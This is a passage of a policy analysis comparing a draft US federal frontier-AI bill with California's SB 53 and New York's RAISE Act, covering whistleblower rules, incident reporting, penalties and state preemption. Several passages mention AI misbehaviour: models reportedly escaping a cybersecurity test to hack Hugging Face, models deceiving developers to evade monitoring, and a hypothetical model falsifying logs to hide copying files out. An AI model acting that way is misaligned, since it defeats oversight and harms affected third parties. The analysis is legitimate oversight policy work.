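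The states would also receive less than the sponsors suggest. Trahan's office says they could get "all non-public information" from the transparency and audit provisions. The bill gives them incident reports, reports on risks from internal use, and auditors' reports, but not the redacted parts of frameworks and transparency reports. It also leaves out the developer's response to a regular audit, so a state would see the auditor's recommendations without knowing what the developer had promised to do about them. The opt-in does not cover the 24-hour reports of imminent danger either, because those go to law enforcement rather than to CAISI.

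Sharing the reports with states creates a security risk. The reports could describe how a company's safeguards failed, which would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services, and dozens of state offices would be harder to secure than one federal center. The draft lets the Secretary make rules for sending the reports securely, but mostly leaves their handling afterward to state law. It exempts audit reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but not from state public-records laws. Many of those laws protect trade secrets and investigation files, but the protection would vary from state to state.

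### Who could report a violation, and to whom

Attorneys general can act only on violations they know about, and a company's staff will often notice them first. Section 113 would forbid any employer engaged in commerce, whether or not it has trained a frontier model, to retaliate against workers who report violations. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer could not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass them, or otherwise discriminate against them in the terms of their work or after they left. Unlike the frontier duties, Section 113 has no expiry date.

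The worker must be reporting an "AI violation", which means a violation of any federal law or regulation related to developing, deploying or operating AI. A reasonable belief is enough, so Section 113 would also protect someone who turned out to be wrong. The report has to go to one of the following:

- a regulator, a law enforcement agency or the Attorney General
- a member or committee of Congress
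- a supervisor, or someone else at the company who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or stop misconduct

Section 113 also protects workers who help with a government investigation into what they reported.

Protecting employees who report internally is important because many people tell their manager about a problem before they consider going to the government. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a major financial law, did not protect workers who had reported a violation only inside their company. Section 113 would protect employees who report only internally.

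The list leaves out independent auditors (IVOs), which looks like an oversight and could be fixed by adding a few words. An IVO would interview staff and rely on their candour. But an IVO is not a government agency, so an engineer who told one about a hidden incident would have to argue that the auditor was "working for the employer". That argument might succeed, since the developer hires the auditor, but employees should not have to deny an auditor's independence to keep their jobs.

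Section 113 does not protect workers who go to journalists or the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Under Section 113, a company could not cancel a former employee's shares for reporting a violation to a regulator, but it could still threaten to cancel them over public criticism, the issue in Kokotajlo's case.

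Workers could not waive their rights under Section 113 by contract, including through an agreement to go to private arbitration before filing a complaint or lawsuit. But the draft has no penalty for a company that gives departing staff a confidentiality agreement that appears to forbid all disclosures. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, prohibits contracts that impede reports to it and has fined companies for using them.

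Workers might well believe such a contract, because the draft does not require employers to tell them about their rights. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California and Illinois require frontier developers to inform employees of their rights and to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The sponsors could add both requirements to the draft at little cost to companies.

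### Proving retaliation

A worker would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the delay was not due to the worker's bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Section 113 takes its burden of proof from a federal law that protects airline workers who report safety problems. The worker has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, though other factors may have mattered more. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

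Suppose an engineer tells CAISI in March that the company concealed a theft of model weights, and the company fires the engineer in May, citing poor performance. The timing and an email showing that the manager knew about the report might be enough for the first step. The company would then need strong evidence, such as bad performance reviews from before March.

This standard is generous to workers, who need it because employers can usually offer another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies. Outsiders can rarely tell who is right in such a dispute, so the burden of proof matters a great deal.

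The draft generally allows workers to sue up to three years after they learn the key facts. But they must first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, and the airline law that would govern those complaints allows only 90 days. A worker who spent four months looking for a new job and a lawyer before filing would probably be too late to bring a case. The sponsors should set a longer filing deadline in Section 113 itself.

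A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. For an engineer with a salary of $400,000 who spent 18 months out of work, the double back pay would be:

2 × 1.5 × $400,000 = $1.2 million

The draft does not specify whether back pay includes shares that would have vested, which often make up much of an engineer's pay at a leading AI company. If it does not, compensatory damages would probably cover the value of those shares but not double it.

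An award of $1.2 million would be large for the engineer but negligible for a company earning $30 billion. The penalties of $1 million a day would not apply to retaliation, because they cover only Sections 111 and 112. Section 113 would therefore compensate workers fairly well but give the largest companies little financial reason not to retaliate. A separate civil penalty would help deter retaliation.

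The draft also offers no reward for reporting violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. The same percentages of a $365 million penalty would be $36.5 million to $109.5 million, which might persuade someone with valuable shares to take the risk of reporting.

### Warnings about dangers that break no law

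Commentators disagree about how well Section 113 protects whistleblowers. Some call it strong because it covers the whole industry, includes contractors and former employees, and offers generous remedies. Sayidali and colleagues find that the draft and two related proposals get most things right, including the reasonable-belief standard, the protection for internal reports and the limits on arbitration. But Bullock calls the lack of effective whistleblower protections "a serious defect".

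The praise for Section 113 is mostly about who can use it and what they can win. Bullock objects to the limits on what they can report, since it seems to protect only reports of legal violations.

Bullock prefers a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is nearly identical to Section 113 on procedure, remedies and waivers, so most of the praise for the draft applies equally to Grassley's bill. It protects a wider range of reports, however:

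| What the worker reports | Does Section 113 apply? | Does Grassley's bill apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A violation of federal law involving AI | Yes | Yes |
| A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security | Not clearly, unless it breaks federal law | Yes |
| A security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI | Only if it breaks federal law | Yes |

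The difference matters because much of what people fear from frontier AI breaks no law. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned the government, before the Hugging Face incident, that the company's test environment could not contain its models. Under Section 113, the engineer would first have to identify a federal law the company seemed to be breaking. Under Grassley's bill, the engineer would need only a reasonable belief that the company was failing to deal with a serious danger.

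The gap is somewhat narrower than Bullock suggests, because the draft would make more conduct illegal. If OpenAI promised in its framework to isolate dangerous tests, poor isolation would violate Section 111, and the engineer could report it safely. But staff at a company with a vague framework would have much less protection, and they may have the most to warn about. Once Section 111 expired, a company that broke its framework would no longer be violating federal law, so Section 113 would remain in force but protect fewer reports.

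An unclear phrase in Section 113 might close the gap entirely. Besides AI violations, the section covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law that protects federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Bullock does not discuss this phrase. A worker could argue that it extends the same protection to private companies, because Section 113 governs private employers and the phrase would otherwise do almost nothing. The company would reply that a private worker's disclosure cannot be "under" a law that applies only to government staff, and that the sponsors' own summary mentions only violations of federal AI law. The outcome is hard to predict, and few engineers would want to risk their careers on it. The sponsors should state the standard plainly.

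Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal government has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for its own employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. Companies might object that the standard is too vague and would encourage staff to report every disagreement about safety, but the federal experience suggests otherwise.

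Grassley's wording protects employees who report a company's failure to respond to a danger, rather than the danger itself. An engineer who reported a serious problem before the company had a chance to respond might not be protected. The law for federal employees protects disclosures of the danger itself, and Congress should do the same here.

Bullock also argues that Section 113 adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect workers who report legal violations. This slightly overstates the case. Federal law overrides most state attempts to ban compulsory arbitration, so Congress can guarantee these workers the right to sue in court in a way that California cannot. Double back pay and coverage of contractors would also improve on the law in many states. Still, Bullock is right about the most important omission.

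Grassley's bill has made little progress on its own. Grassley and five other senators introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to U.S. Senate records. Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter to that committee's chairman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As of July 2026, PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed it in committee, with no recorded activity.

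In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the defense authorization bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment was still pending when they wrote in August.

The June draft's narrower wording is surprising because its lead sponsor, Obernolte, has already supported the broader wording. He introduced the House version of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Bullock reports that Trahan's office has also signalled it may be willing to fix the whistleblower section, so this could be one of the easier parts of the draft to improve.

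## How do the duties compare with California's and New York's frontier-model laws?

A large developer that follows California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would already do much of what the draft requires, because the draft takes most of its structure from those laws. The draft adds regular audits and much larger penalties, but it leaves out several duties that the states impose and exempts some small developers that both states cover.

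### California's law and its first year

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow their recommendations, according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

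California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under the state's frontier-model law, and the state Attorney General enforces it.

The leading developers have published frameworks, though xAI's contains very little. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI denied it, and the dispute was largely about ambiguous wording in the framework. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment still treated these questions as open: how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how the state should sort through incident reports.

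There is little public evidence about the incident reports because they are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary until January 2027.

SB 53's biggest weakness became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that the law did not cover the hack, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack hurt nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models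 escaped during a cybersecurity test. Someone could argue that the test exception doesn't apply because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception, but the developer decides this first and has a strong incentive to conclude that it owes no report.

California responded quickly. In September, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described an order from Newsom that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. On 18 November, the Governor of California released the resulting recommendations:

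- The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident.
- The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

These are only recommendations so far, but the June draft gives the federal government no comparable power to set standards or shut down a model. Newsom also recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. California could therefore soon go well beyond the draft in areas where SB 53 now falls short of it.

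### New York's law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original text and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53, often word for word.

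New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Until then, developers don't owe the state a framework or an incident report. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law, and the state Attorney General will bring most enforcement cases.

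The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with Illinois's as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table below compares the draft with the California and New York texts.

| | The draft | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Trained or began training a model above 10^26 operations, and had over $50 million in revenue; "large" above $500 million | Same computing threshold, no minimum revenue; "large" above $500 million | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
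| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, with no single-incident limit | Same numbers, but from a single incident | Same as California |
| Critical safety incident | Theft of or tampering with weights, failure of safeguards, or loss of control, even if nobody is hurt | Theft, tampering or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | Same as California |
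| Framework | Large developers, within a year of enactment | Large developers, since January 2026 | Large developers, from January 2027, "in detail" |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, including any risk assessments done under a framework | Basic facts from all; risk summaries from large developers | Same as California |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as the draft | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
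| Internal-use reports | A channel for large developers, but no duty to use it | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
| Outside audit | Large developers, every six months, by a licensed auditor | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | All workers, mainly for reports of violations of federal AI law | Staff who handle safety risks, for reports of violations or serious catastrophic danger | No section; general labor law applies |
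| Registration | None | None | Large developers file ownership and contact details |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
| Enforcer | U.S. Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in | State Attorney General | State Attorney General; the new office for registration |
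| Rulemaking power | Broad, but temporary | Very narrow | Broad, with no expiry date |

### What counts as a catastrophe

The draft drops the states' "single incident" limit, so its definition of catastrophic risk is broader. If a model acting without human oversight could carry out 30 separate cyberattacks that each do $50 million in damage, the $1.5 billion total would qualify under the draft. Under the state laws, a developer could argue that no single attack comes close to $1 billion. The draft's approach is better because AI makes it easy to repeat an attack many times.

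Other wording changes narrow the draft's definition, probably by accident. The state laws cover a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to mass harm, while the draft covers harm that happens "as a result of" what the model does. In 2014, the Supreme Court read the similar phrase "results from" in a federal drug law to mean that the harm would not have happened otherwise. If a court read the draft the same way, the definition might not cover a model that greatly helped a group of bomb-makers who would probably have succeeded anyway.

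A more serious problem is that the draft counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available". If one developer published the weights of a model that gives detailed help with nerve agents, a second developer could argue that its own model poses no catastrophic risk of this kind, because anyone can already get the same help from the first. Each careless release would lower the standard for other developers. The state laws avoid this by excluding public information only when it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", and the sponsors should copy that phrase.

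Under the state laws, a fall in the value of shares also does not count as property damage. The draft has no such exclusion and defines property to include intangible property. A cyberattack that lowered a $100 billion company's share price by 2 percent could therefore arguably cause $2 billion in damage under the draft, even if the company's systems were running again within an hour and few people would call the attack a catastrophe.

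### Which incidents the government would hear about

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than the draft's 15 days, but it applies to far fewer incidents. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the draft would require the developer to tell CAISI within 15 days. The developer would have to report the theft to California or New York only once it had led to death, injury or a catastrophe, when a report would be of little use.

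This is the draft's most important improvement on the state laws, apart from audits, and the Hugging Face intrusion shows why it matters.

The state laws are stronger on two kinds of incident that the draft leaves out. They require a report when a catastrophic risk actually causes harm, and when a model deceives its developer in the way described above. Suppose a model used for ordinary coding work falsifies its activity logs to hide an attempt to copy files to an outside server, and the developer catches it before any files leave. If the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, but the draft might not require a report.

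The states' deception clause has its own weakness, because many of the most worrying episodes happen during tests. A better federal definition would also cover deception during a test that was not designed to produce it.

For incidents that all three texts cover, the starting point of the deadline matters as much as its length. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has. In California and under the draft, the clock starts when the developer "discovers" the incident. Suppose a model escapes control and injures someone, but the danger has passed. An engineer finds strong evidence on 1 March, and an investigation confirms it on 15 March:

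- New York's deadline would be 4 March.
- California's and the draft's would be 16 March if discovery means finding strong evidence.
- California's and the draft's would be 30 March if discovery means confirmation.

New York's rule is clearer and harder to stretch. It would work well with the draft's broader list of incidents.

Both states can also accept reports made under federal law in place of their own if the federal standard is at least "substantially equivalent", though New York would still require copies. The draft would probably fail New York's test because it allows 15 days to report, five times New York's 72 hours. California might object to the missing categories. If the sponsors fixed these points, developers could send the same report to every government that needed it, and Congress would not have to displace any state reporting law.

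### Frameworks and false statements

The draft, California's law and New York's law have almost identical lists of what a framework must cover. The main difference is that the state lists include how a company applies mitigations, and the draft's list does not. The drafters probably left this out by accident while rewording the state text.

Small differences in wording may matter more. California's law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each item, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The draft requires "information relating to" how the company carries out each item. New York's wording gives an attorney general the best basis for challenging a vague framework, at least until the Commerce Department uses its power to set minimum quality standards.

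The states are also much stricter about false statements. The draft bans only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, whether in those reports or elsewhere. Neither law requires proof that the developer knew the statement was false or misleading, although both excuse reasonable statements made in good faith.

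Suppose a large developer's chief executive says in a television interview that the company's new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, when the company's tests found that it can. That statement would violate California's and New York's laws, but not this part of the draft. Reassurances like this probably reach many more people than a transparency report, so the federal rule should cover them too.

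### Risks from internal use

California's and New York's laws both have a channel for reports on internal use, and both require large developers to use it to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. The draft has a similar channel but makes reporting voluntary. The Future of Privacy Forum mistakenly describes the draft's channel as an addition to the state laws.

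Both states require a summary every three months by default. A developer in California can choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing the state in writing, so a company could propose sending one summary a year. In New York, the office has to agree to a different schedule. That is a sensible check, because AI companies may use several new models internally within a year.

A developer that wants to hide a problem could still avoid writing an assessment. But its framework must explain how it assesses risks from internal use, so a large developer that never did assessments would probably be violating its own framework. The sponsors could add this duty to the draft by changing a few words, and it would create little extra work for the companies, since they already have to prepare the same summaries for California.

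### Who checks, who writes the rules and what a violation costs

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside audit. Both require large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess risk, but developers choose how much access to give those third parties and which findings to act on. The draft's licensed auditors would be an improvement, despite weaknesses in their independence and in the consequences of a bad finding.

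California and New York differ sharply on rulemaking. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services little rulemaking power beyond deciding which federal reporting rules are good enough to replace SB 53's own. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

New York's office can write whatever rules it needs to implement the law and can consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what a developer did after an incident. For practical and constitutional reasons, Bullock doubts that a New York financial regulator could oversee California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could. The constitutional worry is reasonable, but the practical one seems overstated. Since 2017, the Department of Financial Services has written and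 enforced detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, which also have a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The department lacks expertise in frontier AI, which CAISI already has. But the new office can at least charge large developers for its running costs, so it will not depend entirely on the state budget to hire people.

The Commerce Department's power might be broader than New York's, but it would expire after three years, and New York's would not.

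The draft's penalties are far higher for violations that continue. Suppose a large developer publishes its framework 60 days late:

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| The draft | $60 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million |

The state figures apply if a court treats the delay as one violation. Unlike the draft, neither state law makes each day a separate violation. New York's maximum is higher than the draft's only for a repeat violation that lasts less than three days.

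Even a $3 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the leading laboratories probably comply with SB 53 more to protect their reputations than to avoid a fine. The draft's penalties would matter more. But the state laws tell courts to base the penalty on how serious the violation was, and the draft should too.

### Protection for employees

California's whistleblower rules protect fewer people than the draft's but cover more kinds of warning. SB 53 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. These rules would probably not cover a contractor, or a software engineer outside the safety team who notices a dangerous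 flaw. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation.

But staff who qualify can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The draft does not clearly protect such reports. Its sponsors could combine the strengths of both by protecting every worker who reports a violation or a serious danger.

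Unlike the draft, California's law also requires large developers to run an internal process through which these employees can raise concerns anonymously. The developer must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in them. This could be very useful, because a manager who wants to meet a launch date has an incentive to keep bad news from the board.

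New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law already protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law probably protects a New York worker who warns the government about a lawful but dangerous model better than the draft or SB 53 would.

### New York's ownership filings

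Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 percent or more, so a laboratory that went public would no longer have to name most of its large investors.

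The filings would show whether a foreign government's investment fund owned a substantial share of a private laboratory. They also name three people the state can contact, which could save hours in an emergency. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, though officers of a well-known company would probably be embarrassed if it were missing from the state's published list.

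The draft has no similar requirement. CAISI would have to work out for itself which companies had passed 10^26 operations and which had enough revenue, even though private companies can keep both figures secret. Every frontier developer could instead file a one-page registration listing its owners, its emergency contacts and the approximate computing power used to train its largest model, which would solve this at almost no cost.

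### A developer with $40 million in revenue

The difference in who is covered is easiest to see with an invented company. Tamarack is based in San Francisco and has customers and an office in New York. It has raised $2 billion from investors and had $40 million in revenue last year. It has just trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Assume that it is 2027, that the draft has become law, and that all three sets of rules apply at once. (Whether the state laws would survive the draft is a separate question.)

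Tamarack is a frontier developer under both states' laws, but not a large one. Under the draft, it is not a frontier developer, because its revenue is below $50 million.

| What happens | The draft | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamarack releases the model | No duty | Publish a basic transparency report | Publish a basic transparency report |
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No duty | No duty | No duty |
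| Someone uses the stolen weights and a person is injured | No duty | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| The model deceives Tamarack's monitoring during ordinary use, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | No duty | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Tamarack falsely announces that its tests found no catastrophic risk | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
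| Tamarack fires a safety researcher for warning the government about a grave but lawful catastrophic danger | No clear protection | Protected | Probably protected by general labor law if the researcher works there |

The state duties on Tamarack are fairly light. Its transparency report would need to include only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. An employee could write the report in an hour, and it would contain nothing about whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The ban on false statements and the duty to report serious incidents are much more useful than the transparency report.

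Enforcement is weak too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their civil penalties for large developers, so Tamarack would face no fine under either law for ignoring these duties. The attorneys general might still be able to use their general powers against unlawful business practices. In California, those powers allow court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A $2,500 penalty would not worry a company with $2 billion in the bank, but a court order or a public lawsuit might.

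If Tamarack's revenue grows to $60 million, it becomes a frontier developer under the draft the following January, but its position under the state laws does not change. If someone steals a copy of its weights, Tamarack must tell CAISI within 15 days, while neither state requires a report unless someone is hurt. If it releases a new model and publishes the transparency report 60 days late, the maximum federal penalty is $60 million, which equals its annual revenue. The draft is therefore stricter than the state laws in most respects for developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million, but it requires almost nothing of those below $50 million.

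The result could change again if a company with $10 billion in revenue bought Tamarack. Both state laws count the revenue of a parent that controls a developer "directly or indirectly", so Tamarack would become a large developer and owe a framework. Under the draft's faulty definition of an affiliate, the parent's revenue might not count, so Tamarack could still owe nothing in a year when its own revenue was below $50 million. Copying the states' definition would fix this.

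California's lawmakers seem to have foreseen the problem of rich companies with little revenue. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of "large frontier developer" so that it covers "well-resourced" developers, which could lead the state to count money raised from investors. Congress could more simply remove the $50 million floor and set lower maximum penalties for small companies. Tamarack would then have to report stolen weights, but a fine for filing a form late wouldn't be large enough to bankrupt it.

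## Which state laws would the draft block in exchange, and who objects?

Section 121 of the draft would stop states, cities and counties for three years from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The sponsors offer this block in exchange for the federal duties on frontier developers. Most of the draft's opponents object to this block more than to anything else in the text, and lawyers disagree about how many laws it would cover.

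### What the block covers

The draft defines an AI model as a set of weights learned from training data, so a small spam filter counts as well as a frontier model. Development is what a developer does with a model before deploying it, and deployment means making the model available for use, copying or combination with other software. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives these examples of development:

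- setting objectives for training or fine-tuning
- training or fine-tuning a model, or substantially changing its weights in some other way
- evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it meets safety or capability thresholds

The item on evaluation matters most for catastrophic risk. Under it, a state could not require developers to test unreleased models for their ability to help with biological weapons, or set the score at which a developer must withhold a model from release.

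Section 121 leaves the following alone:

- laws of general applicability, such as those against fraud or discrimination
- remedies under the common law, the rules that judges have built up through past cases, such as a claim that a company was negligent
- laws on what happens when a model is deployed or afterward, including the distribution, offering or use of products that contain it
- powers that the draft itself gives to states, such as enforcement by state attorneys general

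Under the common-law exception, if a chatbot encouraged a teenager to commit suicide, the family could sue the developer for training it carelessly, and a jury could decide what careful training requires. Oddly, a state legislature could not write those requirements into law in advance.

The draft also leaves unclear whether states could regulate a company's internal use of its models. Section 121's definition of deployment does not mention third parties, unlike the definition used for the federal duties. A company that lets its own engineers use an unreleased model may therefore have "deployed" it under Section 121. If so, a state could regulate that use, though the sponsors probably did not intend this.

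The block applies to all AI models, so it also covers companies that have no frontier duties. Suppose a firm with 40 employees trains a small model to rank job applicants. No state could pass an AI law requiring the firm to check its training data for racial bias before release, although employers that used the model would still have to obey ordinary civil rights law.

### "Federalized" laws and displaced laws

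According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by replacing them with similar federal duties, but it would simply displace California's AB 2013 and part of California's SB 942.

AB 2013 requires developers to post high-level summaries of the data they used to train their models. Trahan's office objects that the law has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers must comply along with the largest laboratories. The complaint is reasonable, but the draft would not require even the largest laboratories to disclose their training data. Its closest provision is a pilot program for a voluntary documentation template, which might include a model's training data cutoff date.

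SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. The draft would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary standards instead.

Roll Call points out that the bill text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. A court would apply the same words to all five laws, and parts of the frontier laws might survive. SB 53's rules on frameworks mostly concern how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, which is development under the draft's definition. But SB 53 also forbids false statements about the risks of models already on sale, and its whistleblower rules govern employment. California could argue that neither of these regulates development. DLA Piper writes only that the clause "could" preempt the three frontier laws. The Washington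 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override SB 315 at all, contradicting Trahan's office.

If the sponsors want the federal duties to replace these three laws, Section 121 should name the laws. Otherwise, companies and states would have to litigate whether the section blocks each provision.

By listing SB 942, a watermarking law, Trahan's office may also have weakened the case that the block is narrow. A company can label images as its product generates them, without changing the model's weights. If the sponsors believe part of that law regulates model development, companies will cite that belief when they challenge other laws on AI products.

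### Would a court look at the words or the effect?

Bullock expects courts to read the block broadly. No existing federal preemption law uses Section 121's phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no precedent on its exact meaning. Bullock considers it narrower than "relating to", which can displace any state law with a connection to the subject. But it seems broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on junk email. That phrase displaces a state law only if the law names the subject on its face. Under Section 121, a court might also consider what a state law does in practice.

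Bullock's main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2012. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned both the slaughter of pigs that could not walk and the sale of their meat. The state defended the sales ban as a rule for sellers. The Court disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". It also reasoned that any state could otherwise impose any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on sales.

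By the same logic, a state could not get around Section 121 by banning the sale of any model whose developer had not tested it for bias. Bullock concludes that a law would probably fall if it functions mainly to regulate development, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models. In Bullock's view, this would "almost certainly" cover:

- provisions of a Texas law, known as TRAIGA, against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes
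- California's AB 2013
- Colorado's SB 189, on automated decisions about people
- some California privacy rules on automated decision-making

Bullock adds that many state laws on children's use of chatbots might fall too.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, criticizes Bullock for often writing of laws that regulate "AI development" when Section 121 refers only to the development of AI models. A model is one component of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The reply argues that few companies build models while an enormous number build systems, and that most state laws regulate systems. Section 121 expressly preserves laws on systems that incorporate a model. On this reading, the draft would block the frontier laws, parts of AB 2013, some of the California privacy rules and little else.

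The missing word matters, and the newsletter's argument is stronger on Texas. The Texas provisions concern AI systems, and the state's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Texas therefore does little to regulate models before deployment, and Section 121 covers only that kind of regulation.

However, the newsletter greatly understates how many companies develop models. Its claim is about frontier models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but Section 121 treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result, and thousands of companies do that. A firm that fine-tunes an open model to screen loan applications would be both building a system and developing a model. If Colorado's law made the firm document how it tested that model before release, a court could well block that requirement, even if it upheld the rest of the law.

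*Harris* is also a weaker precedent for AI than Bullock suggests. The federal meat law had no exception for rules on sales, whereas Section 121 expressly protects state laws on "distribution, offering, or use". If a court treated every rule on offering a product as a disguised rule on development, that exception would have almost no effect. Bullock accepts that the exception would save some laws but calls it "somewhat opaque".

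### Testing both readings on a chatbot law

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is among the laws Bullock thinks the draft might block. Under the act, anyone who offers a conversational AI service to the public must make certain disclosures to users, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, take measures to protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools.

An operator could do all of this without retraining a model. A banner can tell users they are talking to a machine, a separate program can scan messages for signs of suicidal thinking and show a crisis line, and account settings can restrict what minors see. Many operators license a model from another company and could not change its weights. The Idaho law also protects a model's developer from liability for violations by other companies that use the model in their chatbots. The law should therefore survive under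 both Bullock's test and the newsletter's.

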